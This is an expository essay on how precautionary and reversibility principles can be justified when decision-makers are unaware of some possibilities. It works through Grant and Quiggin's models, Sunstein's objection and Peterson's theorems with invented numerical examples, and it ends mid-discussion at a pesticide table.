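# Justifying precaution and reversibility when consequences cannot be foreseen

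## Why unforeseen possibilities make rules of thumb hard to justify

Precaution and reversibility are rules of thumb for choices whose consequences nobody can fully foresee. Precaution means protecting against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is real, and reversibility means preferring options that can be undone. Philosophers and economists have found it hard to say why anyone should follow these rules, even though both sound like common sense. The usual way to justify a choice is to list what might happen, weigh each possibility by its probability and compare the totals, but people use these two rules when they suspect that the list is incomplete.

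### Expected utility and the missing state

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, starts from a table. The rows are the options. The columns are states of the world, meaning the ways things might be that bear on the result and that the decision-maker does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. The decision-maker gives every state a probability, P, and every outcome a utility, U, which is a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an option *a* is then the sum, over all the states *s*, of the two multiplied together:

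EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

A rational agent, on this account, takes the option with the highest sum.

*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's philosophical book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, works through a case from Australian environmental history. A conservationist cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. The prickly pear, an invasive cactus, is spreading. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep paying people to uproot it by hand. Her decision table has two states, and she is 90% confident in one of them. The utilities in brackets are invented here for illustration.

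| | Moth eats the pear (0.9) | Moth does not eat the pear (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Pear eradicated (100) | Pear thriving, resources wasted (−10) |
| Keep uprooting by hand | Pear thriving (0) | Pear thriving (0) |

Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89. Uprooting by hand has an expected utility of 0, so she should release the moth.

But she has left out the possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Suppose that this state has probability *q* and that the damage has a utility of −1,000, and let the two original states share the remaining probability in the same proportion as before. Releasing the moth is now worth (1 − *q*) × 89 − 1,000*q*, which falls below zero once *q* passes about 8%. So even an unlikely possibility missing from her list can reverse the answer. The bottom row does not change, because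 the moth stays in its cage. In this literature, uprooting by hand would be called a secure option, because she believes that its outcome does not depend on possibilities missing from her list.

Not every omission matters this much. The conservationist might also have forgotten about drought. As Steele and Stefánsson set up the case, drought changes none of the outcomes she cares about, and considering it would only have helped her better estimate whether the moth will eat the cactus. Forgetting the pest matters more because the pest changes the outcomes in the cells.

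Following the standard theory would not have revealed the gap in her table. The main arguments for expected utility concern consistency. An agent whose probabilities do not add up can be led into bets that lose money however things turn out, and an agent whose preferences run in a circle cannot rank her options. The conservationist passes every such test, since her probabilities sum to one and her preferences are in order. The theory takes her table as given and governs only how she uses it. Another argument is that expected utility matches what she would gain on average if she faced the same choice over and over, but this holds only if the table is complete. With a state missing, her average result over many releases would settle at a different number from the one she calculated.

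The real episode ended well, since the moth that Australians released in the 1920s destroyed the cactus. A decision-maker can therefore get a good result from a defective table, although Steele and Stefánsson note that other biological controls in Australia turned out badly. Omissions can also hide reasons in favour of a choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative, and coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson think hydropower was arguably the right choice, though the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

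### Kinds of not knowing

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under what he called uncertainty, and many economists now call ambiguity, she knows the outcomes but not the probabilities. Roy and Zeckhauser, in *Ignorance*, add cases in which she cannot identify some of the outcomes at all. They divide these cases by whether she realises this. Below, the two kinds are called unawareness that she does not suspect and conscious unawareness.

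| Situation | What the decision-maker has | The conservationist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | All relevant possibilities, with known probabilities | Good trials show how often the moth eats the cactus |
| Ambiguity | All relevant possibilities, with unclear probabilities | She has both states in view but little basis for the figure of 90% |
| Unawareness, unsuspected | A list with a gap that she does not notice | The pest never crosses her mind and she trusts her table |
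| Conscious unawareness | A list that she suspects of having gaps | She thinks an imported species may do something she has not listed, but cannot say what |

Decision scientists can still do the calculation under ambiguity. As Roy and Zeckhauser observe, they elicit subjective probabilities and then treat them like any others. They cannot do this under unawareness, because a person cannot attach a probability to an outcome she has not identified. A disaster can be rare without being unforeseen. Roy and Zeckhauser do not count a stock-market crash as a case of ignorance, because anyone can foresee a crash as a possibility, however unlikely it may seem.

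People who have often been wrong may still not suspect that their current beliefs leave something out. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise their causal models, describes an agent who experiments in order to learn and has repeatedly dropped her beliefs after surprising observations. Each time she acts, she is still certain that the truth lies somewhere within her current beliefs. Rules such as precaution are of no use to her because she sees no occasion for them, not having concluded from her past errors that her current beliefs probably omit possibilities too.

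Philosophers disagree about what it means to be unaware of something. For Steele and Stefánsson, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so a lapse of attention counts as unawareness, as does a missing scientific concept. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson separates two accounts that are often run together, one on which awareness means actively thinking of a proposition and another on which it means being able to understand or articulate it. De Canson argues that neither settles what a person should treat as possible. A film-goer who can name no genres except comedy and thriller would be foolish to bet her life that tonight's film is one or the other, since failing to name a third genre doesn't rule one out. This point matters more for justifying precaution than the choice of definition does, because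 it means that people can take seriously the existence of possibilities they have no words for.

### How lists grow, and when the gaps are severe

Awareness growth, the process of coming to see new possibilities, happens by expansion or by refinement. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting her flat or buy one. At first she considers two states: the rent goes up, or it stays the same or falls. Then she realises that the landlord might sell, which is an expansion because it is incompatible with both states. Later she hears that interest rates may rise. This refines her list by splitting the outcomes of buying into finer ones, such as rent up and interest up, or rent up and interest steady.

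The discovery about the moth is a refinement if the conservationist's original states left open whether it would attack native plants, and an expansion if she had assumed it would not. Expansion is more awkward for anyone who had been calculating probabilities, because the old ones already added up to one and must be reduced to make room for the new possibility. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by including a "catch-all" from the start, a placeholder for whatever they have not thought of.

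Someone who suspects that she has missed some possibilities may still be able to decide. Suppose the conservationist has good grounds to believe that the chance of an unlisted disaster is at most 5% and that the damage would be no worse than −1,000. Releasing the moth would still be worth at least 0.95 × 89 − 50, or about 35, so she could release it without knowing what the disaster might be. But she needs both bounds. If the damage could reach −1,000,000, a chance of about one in 11,000 is enough to reverse the ranking, and if the damage is capped at −1,000 but the chance could be anything, the ranking could also reverse. Unawareness is severe when the decision-maker suspects that she is missing possibilities, when these could reverse the ranking of her options, and when she cannot confidently bound both their probability and their size.

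How far effort can help varies too. Roy and Zeckhauser sort surprises by how hard they were to conjecture. A person could easily have pictured some of them if emotion had not narrowed her view, and could have reached others by thinking harder, but nobody could have contemplated the rest. Another afternoon of thinking about moths may well lead a conservationist to consider the native plants, but the same effort could not have led an early nineteenth-century industrialist to foresee global warming.

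### The two rules

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats formulations of precaution as a family that includes rules for deciding, principles about what to believe and frameworks for procedure. One of the most cited formulations came out of a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, which the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners sponsored and 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists attended. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how the activity causes the harm. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public, and requires an open and democratic process that examines the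 full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

Read literally, the Wingspread wording covers threats that someone has already named but not yet proved, which makes it a rule for ambiguity. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, point out that it could amount to no more than a reminder to take unproven risks into account, which every mainstream theory of decision already does. They use the principle more ambitiously, as a guide for people who face hazards that nobody has yet thought of, and this use, unlike the first, needs a special justification.

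The political scientist James C. Scott gave a well-known statement of the reversibility rule in *Seeing Like a State*, his study of how large state schemes fail. In the passage reproduced in Working Library's *Take small steps*, Scott assumes that planners cannot know the consequences of their interventions in advance. He concludes that they should move in small steps, stop to observe, and prefer interventions that are easy to undo if they turn out to be mistakes. He says ecosystems need particular care.

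The two rules largely lead the conservationist to the same choice. Precaution favours the secure option, and so does reversibility, since nobody can recall a moth population once it has spread. The rules would conflict over a trial in a sealed greenhouse. Reversibility would allow the trial because she can end it whenever she likes, but a sufficiently strict precautionary rule might forbid it because it costs money and may yield nothing.

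### The puzzle

If the conservationist follows the precautionary rule and keeps the moth in its cage, she will find the choice hard to justify. By her own table, she gives up 89 units of expected utility and gains nothing.

Grant and Quiggin show that her predicament is general. The naive rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated as if the agent's list of possibilities were complete. Any other rule has to pick from the same options, so within the agent's model it can never achieve a higher expected value and will generally achieve a lower one. She may have a good reason to depart from the naive rule, since she has probably missed something, but her model cannot account for that reason because it leaves out whatever she has missed.

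Some familiar arguments for caution escape this result, but only because they do not depart from the calculation. If the conservationist dreads large losses, she can build that into her utilities. If she expects to learn next year whether the moth eats native plants, she can include the value of waiting for the answer. Grant and Quiggin interpret one prominent economic defence of precaution this way. On their reading, it claims that risk analyses in practice tend to leave out the value of waiting, and that a precautionary rule corrects for the omission. In both cases a complete calculation over her listed possibilities would already recommend caution, and the rule is a shortcut to that answer. The rule is harder to justify when she has calculated correctly, the answer is "release", and the rule still forbids it.

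Support for the rule therefore has to come from outside the model. There is also a logical obstacle to stating that support. Grant and Quiggin argued in earlier work that, on the standard logical treatments of belief and awareness, an agent cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. But they held that she may still regard the idea as supported by induction, from her own past surprises and from seeing other people overlook things she can see.

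### Three standards of justification

One standard for judging a rule of thumb is whether a fully informed observer would approve of it. Grant and Quiggin suggest thinking of the rule as advice from an adviser who sees every relevant possibility and its probability, given to someone who can follow the rule but could not understand the full problem. In the moth case, the adviser knows *q* and approves of precaution only if it is above 8%. She knows the probabilities but not the outcome, so the happy ending of the 1920s does not tell us what she would have advised. This standard gives a clear meaning to the claim that a rule is good, but the person who has to choose can't apply it because she lacks the adviser's list of possibilities.

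A second standard judges a choice by the reasons available to the agent at the time. The conservationist may know that earlier introductions went wrong, that nobody has studied this species outside its native range, or that she could not reverse the release. She can know all this without knowing what the surprise would be. The standard suits questions of guidance and blame because it requires nothing she could not do. Its verdict can differ from the informed observer's. The builders of the Icelandic plant chose well for poor reasons, and someone with excellent reasons for caution may be turning down a harmless moth. It is unclear how much such reasons weigh against a definite 89 when the conservationist cannot turn them into probabilities.

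A rule of thumb can also be judged by its past results. The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational when it exploits the structure of the environment in which people use it, whether or not formal theory supports it. Grant and Quiggin adapt this idea and allow that a person may come to believe in a rule because it has done well in similar settings. Past results can be observed, but they provide little evidence about possibilities that people were unaware of. Roy and Zeckhauser note that such surprises seldom enter any systematic record, and that people who take precautions against a surprise usually cannot learn whether the precautions made a difference.

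The main positions on precaution and reversibility differ on which of these standards counts and whether anyone can meet it. An advocate of induction hopes to connect all three by arguing that past results give the agent a reason now to expect that an informed observer would approve. Someone who defends the rules as sound procedures can set aside the observer's judgment and ask only whether the agent decided sensibly with the information she had. A sceptic replies that if the missing possibilities are numerous and strange enough, past results are a poor guide to the next case, and the agent's reasons for caution are as incomplete as her table of possibilities.

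## Past surprises as a reason for precaution

The conservationist may be keeping the moth in its cage because the results of earlier decisions surprised her. The economists Grant and Quiggin defend precaution on similar grounds. They argue that if past surprises give a person reason to think her list of possible consequences is incomplete, she may sensibly rule out some options before she calculates anything.

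### Learning that something is missing

Grant and Quiggin (2012) provide the logical side of the argument in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*. They treat a decision as a game, a branching sequence of moves by the decision-maker, other people and "nature", game theorists' name for chance. A person with limited awareness is aware of only some paths through the game. She believes a claim if it is true on every path she is aware of that fits what she has observed. She can therefore believe a false claim if it fails only on a path she has missed.

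This definition explains why she cannot, in the strict sense, believe that she has missed anything. To confirm the claim "there is something I am unaware of", she would have to find a proposition in her model that she is unaware of. But every proposition in her model is about paths she has in view, so she is aware of them all, and the claim is false in her model.

Grant and Quiggin use induction instead. They say that a person regards a proposition as supported by historical induction if she believes it was true at some time in the past and does not believe it was ever false. Suppose the conservationist once released a beetle that began eating seed crops, a possibility she had never considered. She now knows that the proposition "there are possibilities I am unaware of" was true of her when she released the beetle, and she knows of no day when it was false. Historical induction therefore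 supports the proposition today. Other people's oversights can support it too, provided that everyone around her has missed something.

Critics of scientific realism make a similar argument. As Grant and Quiggin note, philosophers such as Larry Laudan point to successful theories that later proved false, and conclude that a theory's present success is no evidence that it is true. Grant and Quiggin draw a milder conclusion because they allow that a person's model may gradually approach the true one as she learns.

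Grant and Quiggin's argument is harder to dismiss than a general appeal to modesty, because the naive rule also depends on induction. Someone who calculates expected utility and stops there is assuming that her list is complete enough, which she cannot deduce from the list. They point out that the decision to trust deductive reasoning in a particular setting must rest on some other kind of reasoning. Whether she trusts the list or doubts it, she is extrapolating from experience, so the naive rule is not inherently more rigorous.

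Experience can also support confidence. A person who has often made the same sort of decision, and has never had the result affected by a possibility she hadn't listed, may conclude that she has considered everything relevant. Grant and Quiggin call such a decision a small world, a term they borrow from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (2008), they asked when a limited model is good enough for a decision. They later proposed treating a decision as a small world whenever what remains of it is simple enough, on a measure of complexity that falls to zero when the game ends.

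Precaution depends on judgements of confidence like these, because the rule is useful only if the decision-maker can say that some option is free of surprises. But she can measure the complexity only of the situation as she perceives it, and on Grant and Quiggin's assumptions, a person who is aware of less perceives a simpler situation. Someone who has missed a great deal may therefore see a simple situation and wrongly conclude that she has understood it fully.

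There is some evidence that people become more cautious after dealing with gaps in their knowledge. In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015) had more than 500 participants choose between a sure outcome and a lottery in 32 rounds. In the first 16 rounds, some participants had full information about the lottery, some knew the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and others had incomplete knowledge of both. In the last 16 rounds, participants whose early knowledge of the possible outcomes had been very incomplete chose high-variance lotteries less often than the rest. Everyone faced the same choices in these rounds, so the extra caution came from earlier experience. The experiment does not show whether that caution was justified.

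### A project with an unlisted hazard

Grant and Quiggin use a one-person model of a project to work out what someone should do once she suspects a gap. In the version below, the project is a mine, and the mine and all the numbers are invented.

The decision-maker can approve the mine or keep the status quo. She knows that mining may muddy a nearby stream, which would be a low-damage hazard. She has never considered that the rock might contain a poison that could reach the region's groundwater, which would be a high-damage hazard. Before deciding, she can pay for a detailed study that would reveal any poison.

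Nature moves first and has four possible moves. The rock may contain the poison and leak it, or contain the poison and never leak it, which is the harmless twin of the high-damage case. If there is no poison, the mine may muddy the stream or leave it clean, which is the harmless twin of the low-damage case. Without seeing nature's move, the decision-maker chooses whether to commission the study at cost *C*. The study would show whether the rock contains the poison, but not whether the poison will leak. She then approves or rejects the mine. Approval brings benefit *B*, minus damage *H* if the poison leaks or *L* if the stream turns muddy. Rejection brings neither benefit nor damage. If she commissioned the study, she pays *C* either way.

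Let the probabilities be 0.1 each for high damage and its harmless twin, and 0.4 each for low damage and its harmless twin. Let *B* = 10, *L* = 6, *H* = 200 and *C* = 1.

Someone who has never thought of the poison leaves out both poison cases, even the one in which it does no harm. She considers only a muddy stream and a clean one, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She values approval at 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 and rejection at 0. The study looks like a waste of money to her, because no result she considers possible would change her decision. The naive rule is therefore to approve the mine without a study. An observer who knew all four of nature's moves would calculate as follows.

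| Nature's move | Probability | Approve without a study | Reject without a study | Study, then approve only if there is no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison leaks | 0.1 | −190 | 0 | −1 |
| Poison present, no leak | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Stream turns muddy | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stream stays clean | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| True expected value | | −12.4 | 0 | 4.6 |

The decision-maker expects 7 from a choice whose true expected value is −12.4. If she approves the mine without a study, she will discover the poison only when it leaks.

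Grant and Quiggin judge heuristics by this second kind of figure, the true expected value. In their framework, a heuristic limits the plans a person may consider, based only on the situation as she perceives it and her inductive judgement about whether she is missing something. She then picks the remaining plan with the highest expected value by her own calculation. The heuristic is ecologically rational if its true expected value is higher than the naive rule's. They compare two heuristics in the same way.

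### The Strong Form and the Modified Form

Grant and Quiggin's first version of the precautionary principle requires a secure option, which they call a secure rule. In the example, the secure rule is to reject the mine without a study. A secure rule may still carry risks that the decision-maker has listed and assigned probabilities, such as the known danger of flooding when a town stays where it is. Grant and Quiggin set the secure rule's expected value at zero and measure other plans against it.

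A plan is subject to unfavourable surprises if historical induction supports a particular claim about it: that nature has some move she has not considered, against which the plan would do worse than zero. The Strong Form of the principle is then:

*Where a secure rule exists, exclude any plan that is subject to unfavourable surprises.*

Grant and Quiggin apply the rule only when a secure option exists, because it might otherwise exclude every option, as critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have argued.

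Under their Proposition 1, if a secure rule exists and induction supports the existence of unfavourable surprises, the Strong Form is ecologically rational if and only if the true expected value of the naive rule is below zero. This follows from the definitions, because the Strong Form leads to the secure rule, which is worth zero, and so beats the naive rule exactly when the naive rule is worth less than zero. For the mine, the Strong Form yields 0 instead of the naive rule's −12.4.

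But the Strong Form also forbids the study. If the study revealed poison, the decision-maker would reject the mine and be left at −1, the cost of the study. Studying first is therefore a plan subject to an unfavourable surprise. Grant and Quiggin think it somewhat perverse for a principle about poorly understood consequences to rule out attempts to understand them.

Their Modified Form makes an exception:

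*Where a secure rule exists, exclude any plan that is subject to unfavourable surprises, unless it can be modified to include a fallback option.*

A fallback option is a way of backing out after a bad surprise, at a cost that is limited and known beforehand. Let *V* be the expected gain from the original plan over the secure rule, calculated in the decision-maker's own model. Including a way out costs her *c*ₙ if there is no surprise. If there is an unfavourable surprise, she backs out and ends up at most *c*ₛ worse off than under the secure rule. The way out counts as a fallback option if

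*V* − *c*ₙ > *c*ₛ

This means she expects to gain more without a surprise than she can lose with one. For the mine, *V* is 7 and both costs equal the price of the study, so the condition is 7 − 1 > 1. She can check this condition without knowing what the surprise would be.

By Proposition 2, when such an option exists, the Modified Form is ecologically rational relative to the Strong Form if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. The proof is short. Let π be the true probability of an unfavourable surprise. With probability 1 − π, the decision-maker gains *V* − *c*ₙ, and with probability π she loses at most *c*ₛ. So

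true expected value ≥ (1 − π)(*V* − *c*ₙ) − π*c*ₛ

If π is below 0.5, the gain is weighted by more than one half and the loss by less than one half. The total is therefore greater than 0.5 × (*V* − *c*ₙ − *c*ₛ), which is positive by the definition of a fallback option. The Strong Form is worth zero, so the Modified Form does better.

Grant and Quiggin's proof also assumes that the original plan's true value is negative. Past surprises do not establish this, but the comparison between the two Forms holds without it.

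In the mine example, the unfavourable surprise is the discovery of poison in the rock, whether or not it would have leaked. Its probability is 0.2, so the Modified Form is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6.

The condition in Proposition 2 is sufficient but not necessary. With these numbers, the value of the Modified Form is 6 − 7π, which stays positive until π reaches 6/7, or about 86%, so the study would be worth commissioning even if four in five sites contained poison. In general, the break-even probability is (*V* − *c*ₙ) / (*V* − *c*ₙ + *c*ₛ), which is above one half for every fallback option. Grant and Quiggin's condition is therefore a safe limit for all of them, and cheap ones remain worthwhile even when surprises are far more frequent.

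The definition of a fallback option can also exclude studies that are worth doing. Suppose the study cost 4 instead of 1. She would gain 3 without a surprise and lose 4 with one, so the study would no longer count as a fallback option and the Modified Form would forbid it. Yet an observer who knew that surprises were fairly rare would advise her to study first, because the true expected value of doing so would be 0.8 × 7 − 4 = 1.6.

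The example also suggests that the decision-maker could be badly wrong about how often surprises occur and still do well by commissioning the study. Suppose that any poison in the rock has a 50% chance of leaking. Studying first is then better than approving the mine outright if the chance of poison is above about 1.1%, and better than rejecting it outright if the chance is below about 86%. The Strong Form does better than the naive rule only if the chance of poison is above about 7.2%, and it does worse than studying first until the chance reaches about 86%. When a cheap and reliable study is available, the case for the Modified Form is therefore much stronger than the case for the Strong Form.

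Grant and Quiggin assume that the study always reveals the hazard, and this assumption matters a great deal. If the study detects the poison only 70% of the time, and she approves the mine whenever it finds nothing, then with the original numbers studying first is worth −0.8, which is less than rejecting the mine outright. The study has to detect the poison about 74% of the time to break even. When there is poison, her loss is limited to the cost of the study only if the study detects it, because otherwise she approves the mine.

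### What induction leaves open

Past surprises are evidence that unlisted possibilities exist, but they do not by themselves show whether the next surprise will be good or bad. A plan counts as subject to unfavourable surprises if some unlisted move would make it worse than the status quo, even though another might make it much better. Grant and Quiggin's case for precaution is explicitly conditional on most surprises being unpleasant. In the model, they assume informally that the decision-maker has already had bad surprises in decisions of the same class.

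Grant and Quiggin use the same inductive premise elsewhere to recommend boldness. In an example from *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, someone has to choose between a development project, whose possible results she understands, and several research projects. She calculates that every research project is worth less than the development project. Grant and Quiggin's heuristic is to fund the best-looking research project anyway, provided that its expected shortfall is within a fixed research budget. They show that this heuristic is ecologically rational if the unforeseen discoveries are worth at least the budget on average and the projects that look better tend to bring larger unforeseen gains. The funder and the mine's decision-maker both know that they have probably missed something, but they should act differently because they have different reasons to expect good or bad surprises.

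Sometimes there is a clear reason to expect the worst. Grant and Quiggin discuss a buyer and an owner negotiating the sale of a firm. The buyer has not thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the firm's value, and the owner has not thought of a business opportunity that would raise it. Each thinks the trade could bring a gain but not a loss. But each can also reason that the other may have noticed something they missed, and because the trade creates no value overall, one side's gain is the other's loss. Grant and Quiggin's heuristic is to refuse such a trade.

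This reason for pessimism does not apply to decisions about nature, because a river or a forest does not gain from a developer's mistakes. Grant and Quiggin describe natural systems as complex, fragile and poorly understood. Fragility would be a reason to expect harm from interference, but it is a separate premise about ecosystems, which a person cannot infer merely from having been surprised before.

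This kind of induction also gives no information about the size of surprises, and Proposition 1 depends on size. Suppose that a leak from the mine would do damage of 70 instead of 200. Approving the mine without a study would then have a true expected value of 10 − 7 − 2.4 = 0.6. The naive rule would beat the Strong Form, so by Proposition 1 the Strong Form would not be ecologically rational. The decision-maker would have the same table and the same history of surprises in both cases. She cannot tell whether the Strong Form would leave her 12.4 better off or 0.6 worse off, because the difference depends on a hazard she has never considered.

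*A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (Grant and Quiggin, 2014) shows how drastic precaution can become when a person cannot measure the chance of a surprise. The model starts with a range of known monetary outcomes and adds two unforeseen ones, one worse than anything in the range and one better. The agent ranks every option open to a bad surprise below all the others. She puts options open only to good surprises at the top, and those with no unforeseen consequences in between. To compare two options in the same group, she treats a bad surprise as the worst known outcome and a good surprise as the best known one.

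These preferences are consistent, but an agent who holds them would rather have the worst known outcome for certain than take any option for which she can't completely rule out a bad surprise, even if that option would otherwise bring her the best known outcome. Few people would want to live by this ranking, and they could avoid it with only a rough idea of how often surprises happen and how bad they are.

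Historical induction provides no such idea, partly because the claim it supports is so hard to refute. One white raven would count against an ordinary inductive generalisation such as "all ravens are black". But nobody can discover from inside her own model that "there are possibilities I am unaware of" is false, because she would need to compare her list of possibilities with everything that could be on it. Grant and Quiggin rely on this in their proof. A single surprise shows that the claim was once true, and a long period without discoveries does not show that it has become false. Under their definition, a person whose only surprise came forty years ago has the same support for the claim as someone who is surprised every month.

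Historical induction can mislead if people's models improve. Grant and Quiggin themselves warn that a claim can hold for a long time and then fail. For example, a 20-year-old has always been younger than 21 but will not stay so. If the decision-maker has been learning from her surprises, she may now be aware of everything that matters to mining, but historical induction will still support the claim that she is missing something.

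It would be easier to test the narrower claim that something the decision-maker had not listed affected a project's result, since she can often tell this after the project has ended. If it happened in three of her last twenty projects, she has a rough frequency. With that and some sense of the usual damage, she could enter "a surprise" in her table with a probability and a value, and she might not need a separate rule. Grant and Quiggin do not take this step, because they hold that the kind of inductive support they describe gives no basis for well-defined probabilities. On their view, the willingness to pay for a fairly cheap study therefore has to be a heuristic.

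Yet Proposition 2 requires a judgement about probability, namely that an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. Grant and Quiggin suggest that this low probability is in some sense inherent in the idea of a surprise. That is doubtful, because something the decision-maker has never thought of can still be common. A person whose past projects nearly all went wrong in unlisted ways has excellent inductive grounds for expecting a surprise, so she has little reason to make the judgement that the proposition requires. If nine sites in ten contained the poison, studying the mine first would be worth −0.3, and she would do better to follow the Strong Form and reject the mine outright.

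### Learning from how the rule has performed

Grant and Quiggin appeal to past results. If a precautionary rule has succeeded in similar settings, the decision-maker has an inductive reason to believe that it is ecologically rational, or well suited to its environment, in the present one. She does not need to estimate the size or frequency of surprises to reason this way.

Their assumption that awareness grows over time gives grounds for this hope. The decision-maker can judge her old decisions better now than when she made them, because she has since learned of possibilities she had missed. She can go back over earlier projects, add the hazards she has discovered, and work out at least partly what the naive rule and the precautionary rule would each have been worth, which she cannot do for her current decision. She need not rely on how the projects turned out, since one that ended well by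 luck can still count against the naive rule if she now sees that its expected value was negative.

But her evidence depends on which rule people have been following. Imagine 100 decision-makers who each face one site like the mine and later compare notes. If they all approve without a study, about ten will discover the poison when it leaks, and about ten more will never learn that it was there. If they all follow the Strong Form, they will reject 100 mines and discover no poison. They will not learn from their own experience whether they avoided a disaster or turned down a good project, so to justify the rule they will have to rely on evidence from people who were less cautious. If they all follow the Modified Form, their studies will find poison at about 20 sites and clear about 80. They will then have a fair idea of what they gained by following the rule, and can use that evidence to justify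 it.

However long such a record is, the decision-maker must also judge that her new case resembles the past ones. She can compare only the features she knows about, such as the type of rock or the depth of the mine, but an unlisted hazard may depend on a feature she has not thought to compare. The resemblance is easiest to defend for familiar, often repeated decisions. Grant and Quiggin say that people may, for practical purposes, treat an ordinary benefit–cost analysis as complete for some of these decisions. Past performance can therefore be most informative about the hundredth mine in a well-studied region, where the decision-maker least needs a precautionary rule, and much less informative about the first mine on the seabed.

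## The charge that precaution is incoherent

Grant and Quiggin's case for precaution rests on experience, but some critics think experience could never support it. They argue that a precautionary rule, once stated clearly, either forbids every option or contradicts other principles that a sensible decision-maker would want to keep.

### Sunstein's objection

Under a strong precautionary rule, the conservationist can't release the moth, because it might harm native plants and nobody has proved that it won't. But if she keeps it in its cage, the prickly pear may smother the same plants, and if she poisons the prickly pear, she may contaminate the soil. The rule therefore forbids all of the options, including doing nothing, because each might harm the environment.

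In a 2003 article that Grant and Quiggin quote, Sunstein objected that the precautionary principle, taken literally, "leads in no direction at all", not that it leads to bad decisions. Even the cost of a precaution can count against taking it, since people could have spent the money on health or the environment.

Many people still find the principle helpful. Sunstein thinks this is because they ignore some of the risks. Someone who pictures the moth stripping a wheat field, but doesn't picture the cactus spreading, will think the rule plainly favours the cage. He attributes this neglect to people's habits of noticing dangers that come easily to mind, feeling a loss more keenly than a missed gain, and tending to assume that nature is benign. He thinks standard risk analysis would give better results on average.

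Sunstein's objection is strongest against a rule that any threat of harm can trigger. He later defended a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It applies when a risk could be catastrophic and regulators cannot assign probabilities to it. Under it, regulators would compare the worst cases and take steps against the worst of them, while considering what those steps cost and whether they create catastrophic risks of their own. He also defended paying something to avoid irreversible harm, because this keeps options open.

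The narrower rule can break the conservationist's deadlock. If the worst result of releasing the moth is a permanent plague of crop-eating insects, and the worst result of uprooting by hand is some lost pasture, the rule favors uprooting by hand. But she has to know both worst cases to make the comparison.

### Peterson's theorems

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precaution fails even when it picks out an option. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proved two impossibility theorems, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other requirements on rational choice. He objects to precaution as a rule for choosing between actions, but allows that it may still help guide beliefs.

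Peterson assumes that the decision-maker can rank outcomes by how desirable and how likely they are, but not that she has precise probabilities. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is worse than some level, which may be vague. X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y, X ~ Y that she finds them equally good, and X ≽ Y that she finds X at least as good as Y. L(X), the likelihood that X leads to a fatal outcome, is a place in a ranking and need not be a number.

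The first theorem concerns a simple precautionary rule:

*If L(X) > L(Y), then Y ≻ X. If L(X) = L(Y), then X ~ Y.*

Precaution conflicts with covariance, the condition that a bad outcome should count for less the less likely it is, other things being equal. Suppose that *q* is worse than *p* and that option X is more likely to lead to *q* than to *p*. If X′ is the same option with the probabilities of *p* and *q* swapped, then covariance requires that X′ be preferred to X (X′ ≻ X).

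Suppose a government must choose between two sites for a dam. Each has an 80% chance that nothing goes wrong. The first has a 15% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 5% chance of losing 10,000, while the second has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 and a 15% chance of losing 10,000. The precautionary rule ranks the sites equally because a fatal outcome is 20% likely at both. Covariance favours the first site because the larger loss is less likely there, so the government cannot satisfy both the precautionary rule and covariance.

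A defender of precaution can avoid this result without giving up much by dropping the rule's second clause. When two options are equally likely to end in disaster, she can then choose between them on other grounds, such as the number of deaths.

The second theorem is harder to escape, because its version of precaution is much weaker. It combines four conditions.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
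|---|---|---|
| Precaution | If two options can lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, she prefers the other | If L(Y) ≫ L(X), then X ≻ Y |
| Archimedes | Making a good non-fatal outcome likelier, at the expense of a worse one, can exactly balance some non-negligible rise in the likelihood of a fatal outcome | For any X, there is a Y that differs only by such an exchange, with L(Y) > L(X) and X ~ Y |
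| Total order | She can compare any two options, and her preferences do not run in a circle | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X; if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Dominance | She never prefers an option to one that is at least as good in every state | If X(*s*) ≽ Y(*s*) for every state *s*, then not Y ≻ X |

Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) gives the version of the theorem in which the conflict is easiest to see. It drops dominance and weakens Archimedes, which now requires only that the improvement *at least* make up for the added danger. For example, a regulator might be choosing between four doses of a pesticide. The numbers are invented, and the theorem needs only rankings.

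| Dose | Catastrophe | Excellent harvest | Ordinary harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Second | 3% | 30% | 67% |
| Third | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| Highest | 5% | 70% | 25% |

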